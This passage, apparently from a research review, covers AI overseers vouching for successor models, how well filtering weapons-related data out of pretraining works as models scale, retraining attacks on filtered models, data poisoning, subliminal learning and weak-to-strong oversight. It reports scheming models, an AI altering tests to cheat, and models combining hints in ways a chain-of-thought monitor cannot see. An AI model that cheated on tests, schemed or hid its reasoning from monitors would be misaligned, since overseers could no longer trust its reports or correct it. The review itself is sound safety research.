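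Overseers may also improve in ways that do not help with the next danger. The same commenter doubted that a system trained to stop chatbots from offending people would reliably judge whether a new medicine would harm patients. Similarly, a code monitor might become excellent at finding sabotage and still judge laboratory biology poorly. Developers would have to show that an overseer had improved on the danger they meant to filter.

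### Whether an unverified overseer can vouch for the next model

A model that oversees its successor has to report danger as well as notice it. If the overseer is misaligned, it could approve a successor that shares its faults, and that successor could do the same, so each model's approval would depend on whether the previous model reported honestly.

The 2025 post accepts that this leads back to a first system that people must align themselves. It claims only that this system need not be much smarter than people or do much more work than they can evaluate. The commenter replied that a system too weak to be dangerous is not necessarily aligned. At the time, Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where a program could check whether it had altered the tests. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to a model will make it more obedient or better at escaping oversight.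 Even a good first system might not be enough, because a small chance of failure at each step adds up over a long chain.

Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the proposal in their book by arguing that an AI able to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should build or trust such a system before solving alignment. They argue that a human-level AI could not solve the problem and, if honest, would tell its developers so.

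The post's author answers that no single genius is necessary, because thousands of agents could work together, each reliable on year-long tasks. The author doubts that an agent trained to follow instructions on such tasks would stop doing so on similar ones. The author grants that the agent might be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in order to pursue other goals later, but is unsure whether it would be. In the author's experience, models that scheme only rarely tend to report one another. A researcher who had tested models for scheming objected that even if observed misbehavior fell to zero, developers still wouldn't know whether they had solved the problem.

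Yudkowsky and Soares's dilemma applies less to filters for known dangers than to alignment as a whole. An ordinary AI system could help build a better classifier for requests about a known nerve agent, and chemists could check the results, so nobody would need to trust the system's motives. The dilemma is much harder to avoid for a monitor that has to judge a superhuman agent's plans, because people could not count the dangerous plans it missed.

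Developers can reduce how much they need to trust a model. As a second line of defense, Shah and colleagues propose treating it like an employee who may be disloyal, with limited access and constant monitoring. An older, weaker model can do the monitoring. It has a longer track record and is perhaps less able to deceive, but its capabilities are further behind those of the model it monitors. A newer monitor would narrow that gap, but developers would know less about whether to trust it.

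### What two expert panels concluded

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, whose panel includes nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations, found that the evidence was still insufficient to determine reliably whether, and how, the abilities and tendencies of current models would grow into a risk of losing control of future ones. This finding is about models, but it directly affects filters, because developers cannot know how well a filter will work without knowing what it will face. It also does not support confident predictions of failure.

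The panel reported early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behavior that their training rewards by mistake. If that continues, an overseer's errors will matter more with each generation, and the overseer will have to become more accurate just to give the same protection.

The Singapore participants looked more directly at using weaker systems to oversee stronger ones. They considered the methods worth developing but warned that some might not scale to superhuman systems. They identified the unverified alignment of AI overseers as a core research gap that matters more as companies hand more of their internal oversight to AI. People at those companies may struggle to understand and verify the system meant to keep them safe.

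They also warned that better oversight methods do not automatically make AI safer, because a company could use them to build models too capable for people to monitor reliably. Each successful test would then give the company a reason to build a more capable model, even if its staff were becoming less able to tell whether the results were meaningful.

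## Experiments on removing dangerous knowledge from training data as models grow

Researchers can study how model size affects data filtering by training two models of each size, one on all the text and one on filtered text, and comparing them. In several such experiments from 2026, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subject as both grew. But larger filtered models still did better on that subject than smaller ones, and even the largest used thousands of times less training computation than today's strongest models.

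### Taking medicine out of the training text

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show real dangerous abilities. Medicine has standard exams, and it is closely related to biology, which they wanted the models to keep. A developer who removes knowledge of biological weapons similarly needs to preserve ordinary biology. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, using more text for larger models.

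Earlier safety filters mostly kept or removed whole documents, which works poorly when a subject is spread across many of them. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. Another classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but roughly half the tokens in those documents were not medical. A document filter therefore leaves in some medical text and removes a lot of other text.

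Rathi and Radford's alternative is to label each token separately. One version, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original token.

To label single tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal states down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They found about 600 medical features in an existing model and labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens with some medical activation, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter". Running the autoencoder over the whole training text would have taken too much compute, so they used its labels to train a classifier that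 needed much less. On web pages not used to train it, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.894 out of 1.

At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal produced a compute slowdown of about 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. An unfiltered model that performs equally well on medical text would have only about 22 million parameters, assuming the usual 20 or so tokens of training text per parameter. That is smaller than any model in the series, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extrapolating the trend for unfiltered models to smaller sizes and should be treated as approximate.

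The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams with no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, except that token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford also had Claude Sonnet 4 grade written answers to common health questions, and it rated the token-filtered models' answers roughly 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes of botulism.

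A developer cannot easily add a data filter late in training. In models of up to 521 million parameters, waiting until 40% of the way through training to start filtering made it about ten times less effective.

One worry about data filtering is that a model ignorant of a subject might not recognize it well enough to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as health questions. A developer could therefore combine data filtering with refusal training, at least when the filtering is done by token removal.

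### What "more effective with scale" means

Rathi and Radford describe filtering as more effective in larger models because the slowdown grows with training computation. A larger filtered model may still know as much medicine as a smaller one, or more.

Suppose an unfiltered model trained with computation C has a loss of A·C^−a on medical text, and a filtered model has a loss of B·C^−b. (This leaves out the irreducible part of the loss, which no amount of training removes.) Rathi and Radford found that the exponent was smaller for filtered models, so b is less than a. To find the computation E at which an unfiltered model would match the filtered one, set the two losses equal:

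A·E^−a = B·C^−b, so E = (A/B)^(1/a) · C^(b/a).

The equivalent unfiltered computation, E, grows as C^(b/a), so the slowdown, C/E, grows as C^(1 − b/a). Both increase with C when b is between zero and a. If b/a is 0.5, for example, making C a hundred times larger makes the slowdown ten times larger, but the filtered model's medical knowledge also matches that of an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much computation as the one it matched before.

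A filtered model can therefore cross a fixed level of danger even while the filter is becoming "more effective". How soon this happens depends on the ratio b/a and, to a large degree, on the quality of the filter. To catch up with the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model, the token-filtered model would need a 7,000-fold increase in E, and the document-filtered model a 30-fold increase. If b/a were 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, those increases would take about 49 million (7,000²) and 900 (30²) times more training computation, respectively.

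The irreducible part could change this. If the filtered text lacks certain facts, the filtered model's loss may level off above the unfiltered model's. E would then stop growing, and a model of any size might stay below the danger level. But if a larger model can work out the missing facts, or learn them from the few passages the filter missed, its loss could start falling faster than the trend predicts. Rathi and Radford mention that such a reversal is possible. Small models may follow the same curve in either case.

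A model's loss on a virology paper measures how well it predicts the paper's words, not how much it could help someone make a virus. The two are related, but nobody has established how closely.

### Larger models and more dangerous subjects

In July 2026, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues published a larger scaling study, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, for which they trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They filtered out research papers on cybersecurity and nuclear physics, as well as code in the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized programming knowledge. They left in virology papers to check whether the models still learned a sensitive subject the developer wanted to keep.

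The result agrees with Rathi and Radford's. As models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close to them on virology and general text. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which they can do from any text. Larger models have already learned that, they think, so more of their improvement comes from facts about the subject, and the filter removes the text containing those facts. They trained only one model of each type at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, so the trend is less certain at those sizes.

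The slowdowns were far smaller than Rathi and Radford's. At 200 million parameters, Roland and colleagues report figures for two other methods, whose results closely followed those of filtering. The resulting models' loss on the removed subjects matched the unfiltered model's after 61% to 70% of its training, a slowdown of about 1.5 times. Part of the difference comes from how the slowdown was measured, because Roland and colleagues compared each model with earlier stages of one unfiltered model rather than with a series of smaller models. But the main reason is probably that each sensitive subject made up only 0.25% of the training text, so the unfiltered model learned little about it and the filtered model could not fall far behind. In Rathi and Radford's data, 18% of documents were medical, so the unfiltered model had learned a lot about medicine.

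Developers should therefore not expect filtering in general to produce a slowdown by a factor of thousands. Material on making weapons is rare in ordinary text, and a small model trained on all of it may have almost as little knowledge of the subject as one trained on none of it.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and that someone could misuse to help design a dangerous virus. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. The score was the correlation between predictions and laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning that a model ranked the mutations perfectly.

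From the smallest model to the largest, the unfiltered models' score on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered models' score rose by 0.071, or 36% as much, though the uncertainty is wide (13% to 60%). Both kinds of model improved equally on other proteins. As the formulas above describe, the filtered models fell further behind on the removed subject while still improving at it.

Maiwald and colleagues also tried removing only some viral families. At 650 million parameters, this mostly affected the models' performance on the removed families. A developer would therefore have to identify every dangerous family, because removing one does not protect against its relatives. But the result is also encouraging, since the models could not easily make up for a missing family by learning from the others.

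### When the filter makes mistakes

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of classifier errors by randomly flipping some of the classifier's labels, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. Even their best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. From that level, a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less.

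Lowering the classifier's threshold could partly compensate. With enough training compute, stricter filters gave a better trade-off between removing medical knowledge and preserving other knowledge, because large models could still learn other subjects from the remaining text. Token classifiers also performed better than document classifiers when trained on labels from a weaker model.

Roland and colleagues tested a much worse case at 400 million parameters by hiding the subject labels of half the training text. Their filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, so it removed only about half of the unwanted material (50% recall). The filtered model ended with the same loss on the removed subjects that the unfiltered model had reached after 85% of its training, a slowdown factor of only about 1.2.

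Their own method, GRAM, did better in this test, reducing the figure to 60%. It adds a small module to the model for each sensitive subject and trains that module on text about the subject. The developer can remove the module afterwards. Roland and colleagues think that once a module begins to specialize, unlabelled text on its subject also mostly trains that module. If this holds in larger models, a developer would not need to find every dangerous passage.

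Dangerous passages that a filter misses could matter more as training sets grow. Suppose 0.1% of the text is dangerous and the filter catches 99% of it. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 1 million dangerous tokens would get through. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the same filter would let through 100 million. The scaling experiments already include some of this effect, because the larger models were trained on more text, and filtering still worked better with scale. But Roland and colleagues' largest training set had only about 100 billion tokens.

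### Three results on knowledge related to weapons

Medicine and Lisp are convenient substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Three groups tried filtering out knowledge more closely related to real weapons, each using either models larger than most of those above or a company's own models, and got conflicting results.

The most favorable evidence comes from EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* (2025). EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, worked with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford to train several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their filter started with a list of about 6,000 terms that seldom appear outside discussions of relevant biology. The stricter version removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 10% of the text. In the milder version, a classifier checked some of those documents again.

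EleutherAI measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a test of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on biology that someone would need to know before working on a biological weapon. The best filtered models scored close to chance, and the milder filter did not noticeably reduce models' other knowledge. EleutherAI concluded that removing too little is a more common danger than removing too much.

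The filtered models could still use the knowledge if someone supplied it. The researchers wrote new questions from the abstracts of relevant papers and asked each one twice, with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but scored almost as well as an unfiltered model when given it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, which generally improves as models grow. If a model can search the web, filtering therefore only prevents it from using information it can't find there.

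Anthropic found a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. In what they call a medium-sized model, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which they describe as a 33% reduction. Scores on standard tests of harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

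This effect is real but small. The unfiltered model answered only about a third of the questions correctly, so the test could not have shown a large benefit. The result also does not show how much knowledge the same filter would remove from a model that could otherwise answer most of the questions.

Chen and colleagues also found that a good classifier does not necessarily make a good data filter. On documents they generated for testing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of what to flag, had the highest F1 score, 0.96. A small model trained for the task scored 0.94. But when they added Claude as a second step after the small model, the combined filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons. They suspect that the generated documents were too different from real training text. Rathi and Radford tested their classifiers on real web pages and found that better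 classifiers did make better filters.

The least favorable result concerns gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025. Casper and colleagues report that a team at OpenAI found its version of data filtering ineffective on these models. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion parameters, far more than any model in the scaling experiments, so one could take this as a sign that filtering stops working at scale.

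Size was only one of many differences, so that conclusion would be premature. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, and they note that developers often do not publish basic details, such as how much text they removed. If OpenAI's filter missed much of the relevant material, Roland and colleagues' experiment with missing labels suggests it would have failed on a small model too.

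How well filtering works may also depend on what developers remove. Casper and colleagues observe that it tends to work for a whole field of science or engineering, but tends to fail for simple behaviors, such as producing toxic language, and for very narrow scientific topics. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pattern for broad subjects and narrow behaviors. A model can learn a behavior from many kinds of text, so there is no single body of text to remove. It may also be able to learn much of what it needs about a narrow topic from related subjects left in the training data.

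Kyle O'Brien, who led *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of online posts, that it is hard to reconcile the positive results from his team and Anthropic with OpenAI's negative one. He calls for more open research, especially on scaling. The most informative experiment would apply one published filter to the same subject in models from a few billion parameters up to the size of gpt-oss, but none of the studies above did this.

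### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the material that was removed from its training data. The protection filtering offers therefore depends on how much material and computation this takes, and on whether those amounts grow with the model's size.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, in which developers train a model on everything and then try to remove the unwanted knowledge. They used an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles a model's internal states on the unwanted subject while trying to preserve those on other subjects. They then trained each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as much, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times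 as much.

Larger models needed less retraining to recover the removed knowledge, as a share of their original training, whichever removal method Rathi and Radford used. The share fell fastest for RMU, a fragile unlearning method, so filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. This growing advantage is a weaker result than if filtered models had themselves become hard to retrain.

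A filtered model can catch up with an unfiltered one after training on very little text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. The smallest document-filtered model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart on medical papers after about 130,000 tokens, and the largest needed only 100,000, about the length of a short novel. With token filtering, the amount rose from 160,000 tokens for the smallest model to 230,000 for the largest, though they also used a stricter filter for the largest.

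Glarou and Jaggi had more success with a method that trains against the unwanted subject. They filtered documents as before, but after every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. At the smallest model size, an attacker then needed about 3 times as much text as with document filtering alone. At the largest, the attacker needed 20 times as much, or 2.1 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of that model's original training text.

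*Deep Ignorance* reports much more encouraging results. After retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers, the filtered models improved on WMDP-Bio but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from what they measured. Glarou and Jaggi stopped training when a model could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on web pages, and a model can achieve this partly by learning how such papers are written. Answering WMDP-Bio's questions about weapons-related biology requires knowing the facts.

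Even this resistance does not cost an attacker much money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run like those in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 for an attacker who already had suitable papers and knew how to train a model. The protection comes mainly from how hard the material is to find, and EleutherAI says it hopes to stop attackers who lack data.

Most viral protein data are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered models on the missing sequences, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The computation needed rose steeply with model size, from at most 4.6 exaFLOPs (4.6 × 10^18 operations) at 650 million parameters to between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. Even 24 exaFLOPs would cost less than $80.

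Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less data, because larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but they also had more to catch up on, and the second effect was stronger. The share of the original training data needed for recovery therefore rose with model size, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found. One difference is that Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Whether retraining gets harder with scale depends partly on what researchers hold constant and which share or total they report.

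None of this affects a model that its developer keeps on its own servers and does not let users retrain. For such a model, the more serious weakness is that it can still use the filtered information when the prompt includes it, as EleutherAI found.

### The distance to frontier models

A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token of training text. The table below applies this estimate to the largest model in each language-model study that gives both numbers or followed the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Developers seldom publish figures for their strongest models, but those models very likely exceed 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The last column compares each study with that level, so it probably understates the gap in computation between the study's largest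 model and the strongest models.

| Study | Largest model | Estimated training computation | Times more needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters | 1.3 × 10^20 | 79,000 |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 4.0 × 10^20 | 25,000 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 3.0 × 10^21 | 3,300 |
| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 440 |

EleutherAI's models are the closest, but they are all the same size, so they show no trend. Rathi and Radford's series covers about a 900-fold range of computation, and its trend would have to be extended another 25,000-fold to reach 10^25 operations. Roland and colleagues' series is a better basis because it covers about a 10,000-fold range and would have to be extended 3,300-fold.

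By the earlier formulas, if b/a were 0.5, increasing Rathi and Radford's largest training run 25,000-fold would multiply both the slowdown and the equivalent unfiltered computation by about 160. A developer could then truthfully report that filtering had become 160 times more effective, whether it removed tokens or whole documents. With token removal, the slowdown would exceed one million-fold, and the model would still predict medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model with 270 million parameters. With document filtering, the slowdown would be almost 5,000-fold, but the model would have overtaken the unfiltered 1.8-billion-parameter model long before reaching that scale.

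## Experiments on what capable models recover despite filtering

The scaling trends above might not continue if larger models became much better at recovering what a filter removes. A model might learn a subject from the few documents the filter missed, or infer it from hints in harmless text. It might also pick up an ability from another model's clean-looking output, or extract useful information from text that seems worthless. Researchers have tested each of these possibilities, but mostly in artificial settings and seldom with a safety filter.

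### Learning from the documents a filter misses

A filter with fixed recall misses more dangerous documents as training sets grow. At 99% recall, it misses 10,000 out of a million. With ten million, it would need 99.9% recall to miss only 10,000. In general, to miss at most k of D dangerous documents, a filter needs a recall of at least 1 − k/D.

A filter with constant recall gives the same protection at any scale if a model's learning depends on the share of its training text that is dangerous. If learning depends on the number of dangerous documents instead, the filter has to improve whenever the training set grows, and improve even faster if larger models also learn more from each document.

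The best evidence on how many documents it takes to influence a model comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training text to give a model a hidden behavior. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that 100 planted documents were not enough, but 250 had a similar effect on all the models, although the largest read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest models' training text.

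The planted documents are only an analogy for what a filter misses. They all taught one simple behavior, producing gibberish after a particular phrase. Missed documents are more varied, and 250 of them might cover 250 topics without repeating the fact that matters. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more documents. They also did not test whether the behavior would survive the fine-tuning developers do before release.

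GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a closer example. Rathi and Radford recall that it learned some basic French from short passages in a few of its English training documents. A filter that judges whole documents would leave many such fragments in place. But this was a single observation, and it doesn't show how the effect depends on model size.

Learning from rare text may also start abruptly. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes sudden changes in how much models learn as they grow and as the relevant text makes up a larger share of the training data. This suggests that the share matters too, at least for some kinds of knowledge. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, a larger model could learn a great deal from the documents a filter misses, even if tests on a small model showed that it had learned almost nothing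 from them.

### Working out a removed fact from hints

Even a filter that catches all harmful text leaves harmless pieces that are informative when combined. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether models could combine such hints. They invented the name "City 50337" for Paris and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance and direction between City 50337 and known cities. No statement named Paris, all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometers away, and the distances contained deliberate errors. The researchers did the same for four other cities. When they asked which city a name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average.

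The models did this without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor reading their chain of thought would have found nothing. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, again without allowing written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. The fine-tuned models had therefore probably combined the statements during training rather than while answering.

Another task required models to combine far more evidence. Each model saw individual flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these two coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' direct answers were not very accurate, but the researchers could identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models from the probabilities the models gave to each answer.

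GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. This suggests that the ability grows with scale, though the two models may differ in other ways, such as architecture.

These conditions were unusually favorable. Each city was the subject of about 5,000 statements, whereas the hints that remain after filtering would be scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. GPT-3.5 also knew a lot about Paris already, so it only had to match a new name to a familiar city. A model that had never read about a particular weapon would have nothing to match the hints to. The models did learn some less familiar rules, such as adding 883 to a number, but they struggled with more complex ones. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would take much more complex reasoning.

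Later work has found that models can infer more than isolated facts. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), which studies how models use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples, notes that models can also infer what behavior their training is teaching them. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) recounts that a model fine-tuned on insecure code could describe its own code as insecure, and that a model fine-tuned to give 19th-century bird names began to act as though it were living in that century. No safety filter would flag a list of old bird names. Still, adopting a persona is much easier than reconstructing a laboratory procedure, and both results came from concentrated fine-tuning.

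### Traits carried by text that looks clean

Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits that have nothing to do with the output, an effect they called subliminal learning. They made a teacher favor a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the numbers became more likely to name that animal as its favorite. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) recounts that Cloud's group did not find this effect when the teacher and student started from different initial parameters.

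Some simplified mathematics shows why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and fine-tuning then shifts the teacher's by a small amount Δ. This changes the teacher's outputs on number prompts by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how small parameter changes affect those outputs. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

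Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student's parameters in the teacher's general direction, and the fondness for the animal may come along. A student with different initial parameters has a different J, so nothing guarantees the overlap.

If a developer removes a subject from a model's pretraining text and then fine-tunes the model on answers from an unfiltered one, deleting every answer about the subject might not be enough to keep the model from learning it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a teacher model can pass on abilities as well as preferences to a student. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, after removing any that contained words about spelling or counting letters. The student's accuracy at counting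 letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on answers from a model without the extra training scored 26.6%. When the researchers adjusted only certain parts of both models, the student reached 59.8%.

The student could already count letters to some extent, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested an ability it lacked completely. They taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random settings. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. When it learned from the teacher's text alone, they accounted for none.

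The researchers call their results an existence proof. They also found that letter counting did not transfer to a student built on a different base model, which scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues, working mainly with models of 160 million parameters, found that transfer between different models is possible but usually weak when the student sees only numbers. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their initial parameters and the order of their training data, only 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

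The closest match to a filtered model learning from an unfiltered one was a pair with the same initial parameters but different training text. In that case, 37% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 2.1 points. For identical models in the same family, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points.

A shared starting point mattered much less when students learned from the teacher's probabilities. With this training, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some from different model families. Many developers train models this way, so they cannot rely on changing the base model to prevent transfer.

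The effect may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it appeared when they trained a small add-on to the model, a common method called LoRA, but disappeared when they adjusted all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favorite animals when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when it had none. Tang and colleagues did see transfer when they adjusted all the parameters of a small model, so the training method does not fully explain the effect.

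The risk to data filtering seems greatest when a developer trains a filtered model on the output probabilities of an unfiltered one, which the developer could avoid by using a filtered teacher. None of these studies shows that subliminal learning becomes steadily stronger as models grow, so they are weaker evidence than the experiments on combining hints that filtering won't carry over to more capable models.

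### Learning from text that looks worthless

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* studies quality filters, but its results have implications for safety filters. The researchers trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and on five filtered versions of that sample. Most of the filters helped the smallest model, which had 15 million parameters, however long it trained. After enough passes through the text, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss when trained on the whole sample than when trained on any filtered version.

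The researchers then added documents whose words they had shuffled. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with these documents than without them, even when there was twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris", and that a large enough model can learn from this.

Larger models may therefore learn about a dangerous subject from so little text that a small model would learn nothing from it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers measured loss on ordinary text and did not remove any subject from the training data.

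The researchers also forecast how much compute a training run would need before it was better to train on an entire archive of 240 trillion tokens than on the 13% that a standard quality filter keeps. From experiments on samples of up to 10 billion tokens, they put this crossover at about 10^30 operations. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs, 5 × 10^26, and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030. They extrapolated to an archive 24,000 times larger than their largest sample, and they did not study training on AI-written text, which could delay the crossover or prevent it.

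If the forecast is roughly right, useful text will become scarce compared with computation, and losing each harmless document to a safety filter will matter more. Developers would then have a reason to loosen their filters just as larger training sets required higher recall. The loss should be much smaller for a safety filter than for the quality filter in the forecast, which discards 87% of the text. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded about 10%, but that share would rise if developers lowered the threshold to catch the last few dangerous documents.

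### Finding a labeller for the most capable model

Rathi and Radford got their labels from much stronger models, which won't be possible for the most capable model in the world. They therefore tested whether a classifier can become better than the labels it learns from.

Researchers trained a weak classifier, built on a 13-million-parameter model, and used it to label new text. They then trained a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model on those labels. The larger classifier became more accurate than the weak one when the labels were for single tokens, but was consistently less accurate when they were for whole documents. One possible reason is that a document has hundreds of token labels but only one document label, so training on token labels gives the larger classifier more chances to average out random mistakes.

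In a separate test, the researchers trained token classifiers on coarse labels, giving each token the label of the sentence or document that contained it. The resulting filters were only slightly less effective than those trained on labels for individual tokens.

These results favor token filtering, but they do not solve the labelling problem. The weak classifier had learned from labels that the researchers made with the help of much stronger models. In the weak-label test, the researchers measured only the larger classifier's accuracy, not how much medicine a model would learn from text that classifier had filtered.

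The lack of a stronger labeller may matter little for familiar subjects. Recognizing that a passage is about medicine takes much less ability than practicing medicine, and the 224-million-parameter classifier was good enough to filter text for a model eight times its size. Current models can probably label text about known weapons for their successors. They are less likely to notice a passage that looks harmless if only a more capable model could infer something dangerous from it.

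Rathi and Radford acknowledge a related weakness. Their classifier detects text about a subject, but a developer wants to remove any text that improves the dangerous ability, and some of that text may not look relevant. They suggest filtering each piece of text by its estimated effect on a model's abilities.

### Whether the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford suggest two ways the trend toward more effective filtering could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip through the filter, or from a few examples it finds with a search tool.

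The compute slowdown would then start to shrink, because added computation would reduce loss on the removed subject faster in filtered models than in unfiltered ones. No such reversal appeared in the scaling experiments, which go up to 5 billion parameters. GPT-4's advantage at combining hints and larger models' ability to learn from scrambled text make a reversal more plausible, but neither shows at what model size it might happen.

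Rathi and Radford think that filtering would remain useful even after a reversal, because a model that had not learned a subject in training would have to reason about it at length. That reasoning would give a classifier monitoring the chain of thought more evidence of what the user wanted. This seems reasonable for a long technical task, but filtering would not help in this way if the model had already combined the hints during training, as GPT-3.5 apparently did with the unnamed cities.

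Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether models can, in practice, develop dangerous abilities from harmless data that passed a filter. They want researchers to find out how much data this takes, how good the data must be, and how the answers change with scale. They also ask whether filtering one subject can unexpectedly affect a model's abilities in another, and whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones. For example, the skills needed to attack computer systems overlap with those needed to defend them.

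Casper and colleagues also ask how much a filtered model can make up for its missing knowledge by searching the web. Human experts find answers in their own field more easily than novices do, so a filtered model might still be worse at a dangerous task than an unfiltered one when both have a search engine. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

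## Experiments with weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A monitor may have to judge a model more capable than itself. Researchers study this by using a weaker model to stand in for people and a stronger one to stand in for a future system, then varying the capability gap between them. Overseers mostly do worse as the gap grows, but how much worse depends heavily on the task and on what the overseer can see.

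### Learning from a weaker teacher

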